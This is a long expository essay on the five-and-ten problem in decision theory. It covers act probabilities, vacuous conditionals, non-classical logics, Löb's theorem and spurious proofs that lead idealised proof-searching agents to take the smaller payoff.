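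Rabinowicz points out that this argument tacitly assumes the agent is certain of its own rationality, and so certain that it would take the five after buying the bet. Even a small doubt about itself makes the odds matter again. Suppose the agent expects to forget and take the ten one time in ten. The $1 bet is then worth 0.9 × $11 + 0.1 × $9, or $10.80, and the agent should still accept it. The $94 bet is worth 0.9 × $11 − 0.1 × $84, or $1.50, and the agent should refuse it.

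Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, replies that the doubt has no place here. If "buy the bet and take the five" is one of the agent's options, the agent is sure that it will carry this out if it chooses it, since otherwise it wouldn't be an option. His own argument also starts from bets. Suppose the agent prefers the ten, and someone offers a bet that pays a fixed sum if it takes the ten. The agent can buy the bet and take the ten, so it should be willing to pay any price up to the full sum. If its betting rate is its probability, it must be certain that it will take the ten. The five is then no longer a serious possibility, and by the weak thesis it is no longer an option. Only the best option remains, and a principle for choosing the best option has nothing to exclude. Levi concludes that deliberators should not assign probabilities to their options, because doing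 so would make principles of choice empty.

He claims that such probabilities can't be used to calculate what the options are worth, which makes them "a useless epiphenomenon as far as deliberation is concerned". He doesn't say that an agent who has them contradicts itself. He accepts that, on this view, Newcomb's problem as usually set up isn't a proper decision problem, because it needs probabilities for the chooser's own acts.

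In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), Hájek raises several objections to the argument. He says rational agents "need not be smug", because their rationality is contingent and their evidence rarely settles completely whether they are rational. Even an agent that is certain it will choose rationally may not know what it will choose, and it finds out by deliberating. An agent that is certain it won't take an option can often still take it, just as someone who has decided on red wine can still order white.

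He also refuses to equate probabilities with betting rates. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars for it, he might lie awake worrying until five in the morning. The bet would change the probability it is meant to measure, and a bet on one's own choice can do the same.

The philosopher Huw Price gives a different reason for denying act probabilities. He says that from the agent's own point of view, there is no evidence about what it will choose. Hájek answers that agents usually have more evidence than onlookers do, because they know how they chose in the past and can notice slight inclinations that nobody else can see. He also imagines that you know a great deal about an agent's situation, work out how likely it is to choose each option, and then discover that the agent is you. It would be odd if your probabilities had to disappear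 at that moment.

Act probabilities can also be useful in deliberation itself. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, uses a model by Brian Skyrms in which an agent starts with some probability for each act and repeatedly raises the probabilities of the acts that look better than average. One version of the rule multiplies each act's probability by its value and divides by the current average value. If the agent starts with even chances of taking the five or the ten, the average is $7.50, so the probability of taking the five drops from 1/2 to 1/3, then to 1/5 and 1/9. After ten rounds it is below one in a thousand. It approaches zero but doesn't reach it in any finite number of rounds, so the updating formula works in every round.

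In this example the probabilities make no difference, because the bills are always worth $5 and $10. Spohn is right that the agent could just compare them. Joyce is interested in cases where the choice is evidence about its own effects. In one, you are considering whether to shoot a tyrant. Thirty per cent of people like you have a brain lesion that makes them miss. Seventy per cent of people with the lesion shoot, compared with only 10 per cent of those without it. Hitting is worth 10, missing is worth −10 and refraining is worth 0, so shooting starts out worth 10 − 20 × 0.3, or 4. But 75 per cent of those who shoot have the lesion, so as you become more inclined to shoot, you should become more worried that you have it. Once the probability that you have the lesion reaches one half, shooting is worth no more than refraining. An agent that ignores what it is likely to do would shoot because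 of the initial value of 4, without considering this evidence about the lesion.

Joyce also requires that an agent act on its valuations only if they are consistent with high confidence that it will maximise expected utility. Because this confidence can fall short of certainty, an agent that meets the condition can still suppose that it takes the five and conclude that it has made a mistake.

Part of the disagreement over whether deliberation crowds out prediction may be about words, as *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* argues such disputes often are. If credence means what an agent's bets reveal, as in a model based on Frank Ramsey's work, then deliberation does crowd out prediction, but the model is trivial to extend so that it doesn't. On this account, Joyce's rejection of the thesis depends on how he uses "intention", "prediction" and "belief". Having a probability for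 your own act is also different from relying on it. Vavova, replying to Hájek, introduces the thesis as a claim about whether it is rational to take predictions of your own choice into account while you deliberate. Someone could reject that use of predictions while admitting that she has them.

Deciding differs from predicting, even if an agent may do both. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) describes neuroscientists who can control volunteers' thoughts through an implanted chip. The scientists tell you, as one of the volunteers, that they plan to send you for a walk at lunchtime. You believe them, so you predict that you will walk, but you haven't decided to. A decision also gives you a view of your future, but you base that view on your reasons for acting, not on evidence of what is likely. When Nesov's agent supposes that it takes the five, it has no reason for taking it. It treats the supposed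 choice as evidence, then uses what it infers as its reason for taking the five.

An agent doesn't have to get its conditional probabilities from the updating formula. Hájek would prefer to treat them as basic, so that "the probability of getting five dollars, given that I take the five" can have a value even if the probability of taking the five is zero or undefined. Rabinowicz also leaves this possibility open. Treating conditional probabilities as basic avoids the division by zero, but the rules of probability alone don't determine the value when the agent is certain it will not take the five. The agent still needs another reason to expect five dollars and not a million.

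## An agent that knows it will not take the five

If an agent is certain that it won't take the five, the updating formula assigns no value to taking the five. The material conditional has the opposite fault of assigning it every value at once. The heavy ghost problem, the second argument called the five-and-ten problem, relies on this.

Imagine an agent that looks through all the true statements of the form "if I do X, the payoff is y", finds the one with the highest y, and does X. Its designer expects it to find "if I take the five, the payoff is $5" and "if I take the ten, the payoff is $10", and so to take the ten. But the agent can also reason about itself:

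1. Ten dollars is more than five.
2. So I will never take the five.
3. So "I take the five" is false.
4. So "if I take the five, the payoff is $1,000" is true, because its if-clause is false.
5. $1,000 is more than $10, so I should take the five.

The $1,000 is arbitrary, since step 4 works for any sum. If the payoff could be any whole number of dollars, there would be no highest y, so the search would never settle on one. To give the agent a definite answer, suppose it considers only payoffs of $0, $5, $10 and $1,000.

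Unlike Nesov's agent, which changed its mind about the bills when it supposed that it took the five, this agent still thinks the ten is worth more. It takes the five because of a sentence that is true only because it wasn't going to take the five. Valuing each bill on the supposition that the agent takes it stopped Nesov's version of the problem, but it doesn't help here, because the $1,000 is already attached to the five.

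### A false if-clause and a contradiction

LessWrong justifies step 4 by saying that a false statement implies anything. That phrase can mean two different things.

One is vacuous truth, which involves no contradiction. If the agent takes the ten, then "if it takes the five, it gets $1,000" and "if it takes the five, it gets nothing" are both true, and together they imply only that the agent doesn't take the five.

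The other is the principle of explosion, which applies only when there is a contradiction. Suppose a consistent theory proves that the agent doesn't take the five. A contradiction appears only if someone adds "the agent takes the five" as an axiom, and then only in the enlarged theory.

The two facts are connected, but they require different repairs. Using a logic in which a contradiction does not imply every statement repairs the enlarged theory, but may leave the vacuous conditionals in the original theory unchanged.

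### Why a sound system never supplies the premise

An agent that acts on this argument takes the five, which makes step 2 false, since step 2 was that it never would. A sound proof system can't prove anything false, so an agent that uses one is safe from this argument.

Suppose the agent acts on what a sound system proves, and suppose the system has proved that the agent doesn't take the five.

1. Everything the system proves is true, so the agent takes the ten and gets $10.
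2. The system therefore doesn't prove "if the agent takes the ten, the payoff is $1,000", which would be false.
3. It does prove "if the agent takes the five, the payoff is $1,000", which follows at once from the agent's not taking the five.
4. So $1,000 is the highest payoff the agent finds, and it finds it only for the five. The agent takes the five.

Lines 1 and 4 contradict each other, so the system never proved that the agent doesn't take the five. Soundness rules out such a proof, so no separate rule is needed to forbid it.

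This assumes that the agent has time to find the proof. Suppose it examines every proof of up to a million lines, stops, and takes the ten. There is then a proof in the system that the agent doesn't take the five, which consists of writing out everything the agent did. That includes the whole search, so the proof is far longer than a million lines, and the agent can't find it in time for it to affect the choice.

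The result also depends on the list including a payoff above $10. If the agent considers only $5 and $10, the highest payoff a vacuous conditional can assign to taking the five is $10. An agent that breaks ties in favour of the ten can then prove that it won't take the five and still take the ten.

### Agents with false beliefs about themselves

Luke Muehlhauser's *So You Want to Save the World* lists open problems in making advanced AI safe. One commenter on it noticed that if an algorithm concludes that it won't take the five and then takes it, the conclusion must have been wrong. But the reasoning seemed sound to the commenter, who could find no false premise and was reminded of the unexpected hanging. In that paradox, a judge tells a prisoner that he will be hanged one day next week and won't expect it when it comes. The prisoner argues that no day is possible, so he stops expecting to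 be hanged, and the hanging then surprises him.

The comparison is a good one because in both cases the conclusion becomes false once somebody relies on it. But the five-and-ten argument does have a false premise, which step 2 leaves unstated, that the agent takes the better bill. Without that premise, the fact that ten is more than five doesn't imply that the agent won't take the five. This agent compares conditionals about the bills rather than the bills themselves, and it is in doubt whether that method leads to the better bill.

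The reader then suggested that the algorithm must be assuming its own axioms are consistent, an assumption already known to cause trouble through Löb's theorem. Another participant thought that a way around Löb's theorem would very likely get around the five-and-ten problem too, but didn't have one.

An agent can still get the false premise from outside. Suppose it has taken the ten every day for a thousand days, and an engineer adds the axiom "this agent never takes the five", which fits the whole record. The next morning the agent derives the $1,000 conditional, takes the five and gets five dollars. Its system is now unsound, but it may still be consistent because nothing in it describes what happened that morning. If the agent also logs its actions and reasons from the log, the new entry contradicts the axiom, and the system can then prove every statement.

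The axiom "I always take the better bill" causes the same problem, because together with the values of the bills it implies that the agent won't take the five. The axiom is also the premise of Nesov's version, so removing it blocks both arguments.

Even a more modest-looking assumption of good conduct can lead an agent to take the five. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* considers an evidential agent that can reason about its own source code and assumes that if it can prove one action better than another, then that action is better, which seems to be no more than trust in its own proofs. By Löb's theorem, a system that proves "if I can prove that the five is better, then the five is better" also proves that the five is better, so the agent takes it.

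LessWrong's entry adds that whether an algorithm is vulnerable depends on what it may deduce about itself. An agent that knows only the rules about the bills never reaches step 2. One that reasons soundly from its own code can't reach step 2 in time to act on it, and one with a false axiom about its own behaviour starts at that step.

It also matters what the agent does with its conditionals. The agent so far credits each action with the highest payoff it can find. A more cautious agent might credit each action with the lowest, and choose the action for which that figure is greatest. Suppose each of them is certain, for whatever reason, that it won't take one of the bills:

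| The agent is certain it won't take | It goes by the highest payoff for each action | It goes by the lowest payoff for each action |
|---|---|---|
| The five | Takes the five, and was wrong | Takes the ten, and was right |
| The ten | Takes the ten, and was wrong | Takes the five, and was right |

The cautious agent in the bottom row loses five dollars without believing anything false. It is certain that it won't take the ten, so "if I take the ten, I get nothing" is vacuously true, and the agent rejects the ten on that basis. Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the same pattern in *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, in which an agent becomes sure of its action, infers that something terrible would follow any other, and so takes the action it was sure of.

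Soundness does not prevent this. An agent that takes an action because of a vacuous conditional makes the if-clause true, which tests the conditional. But if the conditional leads the agent to avoid the action, the if-clause stays false and the conditional is never tested. This happens in Fallenstein's example, where the agent takes the five after proving that taking the ten yields 1.

### The dispute over the name

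Muehlhauser seems to have first explained the five-and-ten problem in the words of Stuart Armstrong, another researcher who wrote on LessWrong. Armstrong's explanation was evidently the argument from a false if-clause, since the reader who thought of the unexpected hanging was responding to an algorithm that first concludes it won't take the five. Nesov objected that this was a different problem, part of which Slepnev had recently addressed, and gave the money-optimizer's argument as the correct version. Muehlhauser acknowledged that some people thought Drescher's account was more accurate, and wished somebody would write a short paper he could cite instead. The essay now credits the description to Drescher but notes that Drescher doesn't use the two bills.

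LessWrong's entry has changed in the same direction. An older text, which also appeared on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's sister site for technical work, defined the five-and-ten problem only as the heavy ghost argument. Editors later put the money-optimizer's argument first, in Nesov's wording, and relabelled the heavy ghost as "another version". They also added an opening sentence that presents the whole problem as one about logical counterfactuals.

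Nesov has the better historical case, because Drescher's agent with its numbered actions reasons like the money-optimizer and never uses a vacuous conditional. But the broader definition is also reasonable. In both arguments, an agent's knowledge of itself distorts its estimate of an action, and an account of what would happen if the agent took the five would correct both estimates. The difference matters mainly for how to fix the agents. Nesov's agent has to stop treating its choice as evidence about the bills, but that change would not help an agent that acts on vacuous conditionals.

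### Logics without explosion

One could also grant that the agent won't take the five and object to step 4 instead. A sentence about a thousand dollars that is true only because the agent doesn't take the five seems a poor reason to take the five. Logicians have long made similar complaints. In 1912 C. I. Lewis objected that in classical logic a falsehood implies any proposition, and in 1928 Ivan Orlov published what historians count as the first relevance logic.

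In a relevance logic, "if A then B" requires a connection between A and B. If such a conditional is provable by logic alone, A and B must share at least one component statement, and even that isn't always enough. "I don't take the five" therefore no longer yields "if I take the five, I get $1,000". The agent can still use "if I take the five, I get $5" as a premise about the bills. In the simplest version of the choice, a relevance logic keeps the right conditionals and removes the wrong one.

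It helps less when the agent is a program reasoning about its own output. Suppose the program returns the value of the bill it takes, and its payoff equals that value. Suppose also that it returns 10 and has proved that it does. It then works out what would follow if it returned 5.

1. The output is 5, by supposition, and it is also 10. So 5 = 10.
2. Subtract 5 from both sides: 0 = 5.
3. Multiply both sides by 199: 0 = 995.
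4. Add 5 to both sides: 5 = 1,000.
5. The payoff equals the output, which is 5, so the payoff is 1,000.

Each line of the derivation uses the one before it, and none brings in an unrelated subject. The supposition leads to $1,000 by ordinary arithmetic, so requiring relevance gives no reason to reject the derivation. The supposition also leads to $5, in far fewer steps. The program now has two relevant conditionals about the five, and the logic doesn't favour either.

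A paraconsistent logic rejects the principle of explosion. Relevance logics are one kind. The usual derivation of explosion goes from A to "A or B", and then from "A or B" and "not A" to B, so blocking it requires giving up at least one of these inferences. The Logic of Paradox, which Florencio Asenjo proposed in 1966 and Graham Priest later popularised, gives up the second. It allows a statement to be both true and false. Let "I take the five" be both, and let "I get $1,000" be only false. Then "I take the five or I get $1,000" and "I don't take the five" are both true, but "I get $1,000" is not, so the contradiction no longer implies that I get $1,000.

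Using the Logic of Paradox doesn't change the agent's choice, because it has the same logical truths as classical logic. In both, "not A" implies "not A or B", which is the material conditional "if A then B". An agent that knows it won't take the five will therefore still count "if I take the five, I get $1,000" as true, and will still take the five. The Logic of Paradox stops a contradiction from implying everything, but step 4 requires only a false if-clause.

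The Logic of Paradox also removes inferences that the agent needs. We can change the example so that "I get $5" is the simply false sentence, rather than "I get $1,000". "I take the five" is still both true and false, and "if I take the five, I get $5" is true because its if-clause is false. Yet "I get $5" doesn't follow, so an agent that supposes it takes the five can't conclude that it would have five dollars. For reasons like this, defenders of the logic usually add a stronger conditional. Someone then has to decide which of the stronger conditionals about taking the five are true, which was the agent's original question.

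Taylor has proposed a model of the choice in linear logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Linear Logic* (2006) explains that this logic treats formulas as resources. A proof must use each premise exactly once, except for specially marked formulas, so "A dollar gives a candy bar" describes a vending machine that keeps the dollar. In Taylor's model, the agent begins with a resource called Start, which it can exchange for either five dollars or ten. Either exchange uses up Start, so the agent can't make both. The agent looks for the proof that ends with the most money, and takes the ten.

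Taylor then adds the agent's program to the model. Taking a bill also produces a token that records which bill the agent took, and from this token the agent can infer that its program returns that answer. The agent gets the token only by acting, so it can't use this inference to work out its choice in advance. The model would fail if the program had to answer within a fixed number of steps, because the agent could then run the program and learn its choice before acting.

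So the model prevents the agent from reaching step 2 but leaves the principle of explosion in place. If the agent became certain that its program returned "five", it could derive a contradiction from the assumption that it takes the ten, and from that contradiction it could prove that taking the ten pays a million dollars. An agent that maximised its guaranteed payoff would then take the ten, which would make the certainty false. This is the heavy ghost argument with the five and the ten swapped, and it refutes itself in the same way.

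One reader had expected a more radical use of linear logic, in which the agent could use an assumption about its own action only once and so couldn't reason in circles about itself. But the same reader noted that reasoning about Newcomb's problem has to use the output of the agent's program twice, because that output determines both what the predictor foresees and which boxes the agent takes. Taylor's model avoids this problem because the agent can copy its tokens freely.

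A critic replied in *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* that the problem arises only from an attempt to "hack logical-if to substitute for counterfactual-if" in order to use proof systems. The critic expected almost any other formalism to avoid the problem, so avoiding it seemed only weak evidence for this one. Taylor answered that the model was meant instead to show how an agent could have real choices and still believe that they match the output of a fixed program. She added that evidential decision theory, which doesn't rely on the logical "if", also fails when an agent is certain of taking the five. The critic conceded that the problem was broader than it had seemed, but still thought it hard only for systems with a particular weakness.

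The critic is right about the evidence. In Taylor's model the five pays $5 because she wrote a rule that says so, and the logic only keeps other conclusions from interfering with that rule. Without such a rule, the agent has to work out for itself what the five would pay. Schwarz finds this gap in functional decision theory, a later theory by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in which the agent supposes, for each possible output, that its decision procedure gives that output. All but one of these suppositions are mathematically false. Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how to compute the probability of an outcome under a false supposition, and they present this as the theory's main open question.

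Schwarz asks why Yudkowsky and Soares chose an impossible supposition. The agent could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who takes the five". This leads to no contradiction, because such agents could exist, and one would presumably end up with five dollars. But such an agent might not follow functional decision theory, and Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the agent stays certain it follows the theory whatever it supposes. Schwarz guesses that they have a reason for this assumption, but they don't give one.

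## A program that proves the ten is worth nothing

In Fallenstein's example, an agent takes the five after proving that the ten yields 1. The proof may be valid, but it is hard to see how an agent would come across it. Demski and Garrabrant show how with two short programs, an agent called A and a universe called U. A works like this:

1. For a long but limited time, it searches for proofs of sentences of the form "if A returns 5, the payoff is x, and if A returns 10, the payoff is y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.
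2. If it finds a proof of such a sentence in which x is greater than y, it returns 5.
3. Otherwise it returns 10.

U runs A and pays 10 if A returns 10 and 5 if A returns 5.

A takes the ten by default and switches to the five only if it can prove that the five pays more. If its search for a proof is long enough, A always takes the five, even though one would expect it never to find such a proof.

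### How a program can refer to itself

A searches for proofs about A and U, so it needs the code of both. But a program can't simply contain a complete copy of itself, because the copy would have to contain another copy, and so on. Programmers get around this by quining, a technique named after the philosopher W. V. Quine. It also works in English:

Write out the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write out the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

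Following this instruction produces the whole instruction, including the part in quotation marks. Similarly, A can contain a text with a gap and a command to fill the gap with the text itself, which produces A's own code. A can also produce U's code, since it is only a few lines that call A.

Sentences of arithmetic can refer to themselves by a similar method. Kurt Gödel showed how to assign a number to every formula and every proof, so that a statement about proofs becomes a statement about whole numbers. Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for whole numbers, can therefore prove statements about what it can prove.

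### Löb's theorem

Martin Löb proved in 1955 that if a system of arithmetic proves "if P is provable in this system, then P", it also proves P.

The premise "if P is provable, then P is true" looks harmless, but a system that can prove it can also prove P. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) gives the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics. If the system could prove that the hypothesis is true if provable, it would also prove the hypothesis, even if the hypothesis were false. When P is a contradiction, the premise amounts to saying that the system is consistent. So a system that proves its own consistency also proves a contradiction, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

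The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence S that means "if S is provable, then P". It also relies on the system's ability to check proofs, including its own.

1. By construction, S is equivalent to "if S is provable, then P".
2. So if S is provable, "if S is provable, then P" is provable too.
3. If S is provable, the system can check the proof, so "S is provable" is also provable.
4. From lines 2 and 3, if S is provable, then P is provable.
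5. We assumed that the system proves "if P is provable, then P". So if S is provable, then P.
6. Line 5 is the sentence S itself, so the system has proved S.
7. S is therefore provable, and by line 5, P.

For most sentences P, the system can prove the premise "if P is provable, then P" only if it can already prove P. A program that acts on proofs can change this, because finding a proof of P may lead it to do something that makes P true.

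### How A comes to take the five

Let P be the sentence "if A returns 5, the payoff is 5, and if A returns 10, the payoff is 0".

1. Suppose P has a proof short enough for A to find.
2. In P, x is 5 and y is 0, so on finding the proof A returns 5.
3. U then pays 5, so "if A returns 5, the payoff is 5" is true.
4. A doesn't return 10, so "if A returns 10, the payoff is 0" is vacuously true.
5. Both halves of P are true, so P is true.
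6. Lines 1 to 5 use only the code of A and U, so the system can go through them itself. It proves "if P is provable, then P".
7. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P.
8. A finds a proof of P, returns 5 and gets five dollars.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. It contains no mistake, and the system that produces it can be sound. The system also proves "if A returns 10, the payoff is 10", which follows from U's code. This doesn't contradict P, since both sentences about the ten are true when A doesn't return 10. But A never compares the two sentences, because its code returns 5 as soon as it finds any proof in which x is greater than y.

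The agent takes the five because it has proved that the ten is worth nothing, and that conclusion is true only because it takes the five. More thinking wouldn't help, because the agent would find no error in its proof however long it checked. Since it never takes the ten, it also never sees what the ten pays.

### Why the ten gets no such proof

The same argument doesn't work for the ten. Let R be "if A returns 10, the payoff is 10, and if A returns 5, the payoff is 0". In R, x is 0 and y is 10, so A does nothing in response to a proof of R. A returns 10 only if its search ends without finding a proof in which x is greater than y, and a proof of R doesn't show that there are no such proofs. The system therefore can't derive "A returns 10" from "R is provable", and Löb's theorem doesn't apply. R is false, since A returns 5 and gets 5.

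The asymmetry comes entirely from A's code, which takes the five if it finds a proof and the ten otherwise. If a programmer swapped the two, so that A took the ten if it found a proof that the ten pays more and the five otherwise, A would take the ten.

### How long the search has to be

Löb's original theorem concerns proofs of any length, but A stops searching after a certain time. If the shortest proof of P were too long for A to find, line 2 would fail. Critch proved a version of the theorem that deals with this limit, measuring proofs in characters because a three-line proof could still be too long for any computer to store.

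Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f(k) be a limit on the length of proofs. Suppose the system proves, for every k, "if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k)". Then the system proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. The limit f(k) has to grow fast enough to leave room for the steps that prove facts about the system's own proofs. How fast depends on how much longer it takes to prove that a proof exists than to write out the proof itself. Critch expects the increase to be roughly proportional to the proof's length for practical theorem provers, in which case any limit that grows faster than the logarithm of k is enough. The system must also be able to represent computable functions, write numbers compactly and use abbreviations.

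We can apply this to a version of A that reads proofs of up to k characters. Let p(k) be the sentence P for that version, and let f(k) be k. Lines 1 to 5 work as before, so p(k) is provable for every k above some threshold. The proof of p(k) consists of a fixed part and a short addition that writes out k. A limit of a million takes only about 20 binary digits to write. The limit therefore grows much faster than the length of the proof, and once the limit is high enough, the program finds the proof. With a very low limit, A can't complete any relevant proof and takes the ten, so it gets more money than it would with a high limit.

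The theorem doesn't specify how high the threshold is. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, lists a closely related open problem: given a proof of the premise of Löb's theorem, how long can the shortest proof of its conclusion be? Levine also asks for an explicit threshold for a pair of cooperating programs that Critch studied. Finding it would require checking one of the theorem's conditions in a specific proof system and using a repaired version of Critch's argument about the programs.

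### Trying the shortest proofs first

A is biased because it responds only to proofs that favour the five. A more even-handed agent would accept any proof that assigns a payoff to each action, then take the action with the higher payoff. Its choice would depend on which proof it found first. Demski and Garrabrant expect it to take the ten if it tries short proofs first, because it is very easy to show from U's code that the five pays 5 and the ten pays 10.

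This works only while U is simple. Suppose the honest proof takes 2,000 characters and the shortest spurious one takes 50,000. Now suppose U does a long calculation before paying out the ten. The honest proof has to include that calculation, so it grows to a million characters. The spurious proof relies only on A's not returning 10, so it doesn't have to cover what U does when A returns 10. It stays at about 50,000 characters and is now the shorter of the two.

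Demski and Garrabrant say that the shortest proof in such a universe will be spurious, but they don't give a full derivation. The argument for A doesn't apply directly, because the even-handed agent might find some other proof before it reaches P. The system can prove "if P is provable, then P" only if it can also show that the agent doesn't find another proof first.

It doesn't help much either if the agent is unsure whether it faces this choice. Suppose A is 95 per cent certain that U is the universe described above, and gives the other 5 per cent to a universe that pays nothing whatever A does. The five is then worth $4.75 on average and the ten $9.50. Suppose A compares these averages, and let P be "if A returns 5, the average payoff is 4.75, and if A returns 10, it is 0". If A finds a proof of P, it returns 5, which makes the first half of P true and the second half vacuously true, so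 the earlier argument still applies. A's doubt is about the universe, and A can still prove what its own code returns.

### A proof supplied by a hostile searcher

The original proof-searching agent was Slepnev's, from 2010. As Fallenstein describes it, it looks for a theorem of the form "if I take this action, the payoff is n" for every action, and takes the action with the highest n. Fallenstein was the first to point out that spurious proofs could mislead such an agent, and others asked for a precise example. Slepnev supplied one in March 2012, posting as cousin_it (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*. (UDT is updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses a whole policy by what would follow if its algorithm adopted that policy.)

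Slepnev's agent receives a proof from outside and checks it. If the proof is valid and shows that one action has a certain payoff and that no other action pays more, the agent takes that action. Otherwise it decides for itself. The proof has to mention what the agent does when given that very proof, but a proof cannot contain its own full text. Slepnev therefore has a second program, Q, produce the proof, so that the proof can refer to Q instead of quoting itself.

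Q searches for a proof of the sentence X: "if the agent takes the five when given Q's proof, the payoff is 5, and if it does anything else, the payoff is at most 5".

1. Suppose X is provable. Then Q finds a proof of it and hands it to the agent.
2. The proof is valid, so the agent takes the five.
3. The payoff is 5, so the first half of X is true. The second half is vacuously true.
4. The system can carry out this reasoning, so it proves "if X is provable, then X". By Löb's theorem, it proves X.

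Q therefore finds its proof, and the agent takes the five even though the ten was available. Slepnev concluded that an agent can't safely use just any source of valid proofs, because valid proofs can make it choose arbitrary actions.

In the discussion, Nesov pointed out that Q is dangerous because it rejects the natural arguments about the bills and accepts only the one it is searching for, and the agent acts on whatever Q finds. An ordinary search would accept any proof. Demski and Garrabrant's program has the same one-sidedness in its own code, so it can go wrong without a hostile partner.

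Another reader asked whether someone could design a universe to trap even an agent that simply lists proofs by length and acts on the first suitable one. Slepnev didn't know. A commenter tried several times to build such a universe. Slepnev objected to one attempt because the agent might find a different proof earlier, and the commenter withdrew another as wrong. Slepnev also warned that a designer could produce a bad searcher by accident, for example by having it start with the actions that are likely to have short proofs. If the long calculation in U ended in a payoff of 0 instead of 10, a spurious proof could lead the agent to the right choice, which would make the fault hard to notice.

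### Agents that compare and agents that don't

In a 2013 note, Fallenstein asks which kinds of agent are vulnerable. In a design by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, an agent takes an action only after proving that the action achieves its goal. If the goal is a payoff of at least 7, the agent is a satisficer, which accepts anything that is good enough. A spurious proof can't lead this agent to take the five. It would first have to prove "if I take the five, the payoff is at least 7". Taking the five would then make that sentence false, and a sound system can't prove a false sentence.

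A maximizer also has to prove something about the actions it rejects. If it doesn't take the ten, the statement "if I take the ten, I get nothing" is vacuously true, so even a sound proof system can prove it.

The problem also affects realistic agents, even though they can rarely prove that an action is the best of all. Fallenstein's third kind of agent, the "meliorizer", has a fallback action and departs from it only if it can prove that some other action yields more. This requirement seems modest, but it still involves comparing actions.

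| Agent | What it must prove before taking the five | Can a spurious proof lead it to the five? |
|---|---|---|
| Satisficer that wants at least $7 | The five pays at least 7 | No |
| Maximizer | A payoff for each bill, with the five's higher | Yes |
| Meliorizer whose fallback is the ten | The five pays more than the ten | Yes |

Demski and Garrabrant's program is a meliorizer with the ten as its fallback. A satisficer avoids the problem, but someone has to decide what is good enough. If its designer sets the threshold at $3, it may correctly judge that the five is good enough, take it, and end up with $5 less than it could have had.

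### What the order of search decides

*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) works out how the order in which an agent searches for proofs affects its choice. It begins with the step from "there is a proof" to "the agent will find it". The agent can take this step only if it knows, for example, that if there is a proof that the ten pays 0, it comes before any proof that the ten pays something else. The step can't be available for both bills, because the agent could then prove both that it takes the five and that it takes the ten, and Peano arithmetic would be inconsistent.

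His agent has a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether Peano arithmetic proves a given statement, so its search for proofs needs no time limit. The agent chooses among finitely many numbered actions. For each action, it goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and stores the first one for which it can prove "if I take this action, I get this payoff". It then takes the action with the highest stored payoff. The payoff depends only on the action, and the statement giving each action's correct payoff is provable.

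Benson-Tilsen first proves, as a lemma, that for each action the agent stores either the true payoff or the first payoff on its list. Suppose it stored something other than the true payoff. Then the system would prove both that the action pays this amount and that it pays the true amount, and so would prove that the agent doesn't take the action. Every payoff for that action would then be vacuously provable, so the agent would have stopped at the first one on the list.

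The main theorem needs two definitions. In every comparison, ties go to the higher-numbered action.

- One action dominates another if its true payoff and the first payoff on its list are both higher than the first payoff on the other's list.
- An action is safe if it dominates every action with a higher true payoff, and no action with a lower true payoff dominates it.

The theorem is that exactly one action is safe and the agent takes it. Benson-Tilsen uses Löb's theorem again to show that the agent takes only safe actions. The argument is by contradiction, from the assumption that the agent takes an unsafe action. If the agent provably avoided that action, it would store a higher payoff for another one, and so would in fact avoid the unsafe one. By Löb's theorem, the agent therefore provably avoids the unsafe action. Since the system is sound, the agent avoids it, which contradicts the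 assumption.

Taking the five is action 1 and taking the ten is action 2. The agent takes the five exactly when the first payoff it tries for the ten is less than 5 and less than the first payoff it tries for the five.

| First payoff tried for the five | First payoff tried for the ten | The agent takes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or 10 | 0 | The five |
| 0 | 0 | The ten |
| 0, 5 or 10 | 5 or 10 | The ten |

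When the agent tries 0 first for both bills, it takes the ten, but it values the five incorrectly. It proves that it won't take the five, and so stores a spurious payoff of 0 for it. If we swap the action numbers without changing the money, so that the ten is action 1, the tie between the two zeros goes the other way and the agent takes the five.

It follows as a corollary that a designer who knows only the available actions and the possible payoffs can guarantee the best available payoff only by having the agent try the highest possible payoff first for every action (or, if there is no highest, a symbol that counts as higher than any number). Any other starting point fails in some universe, although it may work in this one. With the highest payoff first, an agent that could prove it won't take the ten would give the ten the highest possible value. Soundness rules out such a proof, as it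 did for the agent in the heavy ghost argument. Benson-Tilsen notes that this order works like the chicken rule, under which an agent takes any action it proves it won't take.

### Whether anyone would write such a program

One reader of Demski and Garrabrant's example couldn't see what had gone wrong. The code returns 5 when it finds a certain kind of proof, and it finds one. It wasn't written to pick the largest payoff, so it can't have failed at that.

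Demski agreed that the program doesn't compute a maximum, but replied that an agent is supposed to do well, and this one takes five dollars when it could have had ten. The example matters because somebody who had never heard of spurious proofs might write such a program by accident. According to Demski, the code came from something similar that someone had seriously proposed. People who build theorem provers usually think of proofs as fixed, and don't expect the order of the search to affect which theorems are true, but it can when the theorems are about the searching program.

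The reader also suggested a repair. A returns 5, so the sentence about the two payoffs is true whenever x is 5, whatever y is. For a version of A with its outputs reversed, which returns 10, the sentence is true whenever y is 10, whatever x is. Only the correct payoffs, x = 5 and y = 10, make it true for both programs. The reader wasn't sure that this would work in general. Demski pointed out that the problem also goes away if the agent reasons only about its surroundings and ignores what it knows about its own code. But the aim was to find a way of choosing that doesn't require separating the agent from its surroundings.

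### Programs that prove each other cooperative

The step that leads A to the five can also be useful. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In Critch's version, each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

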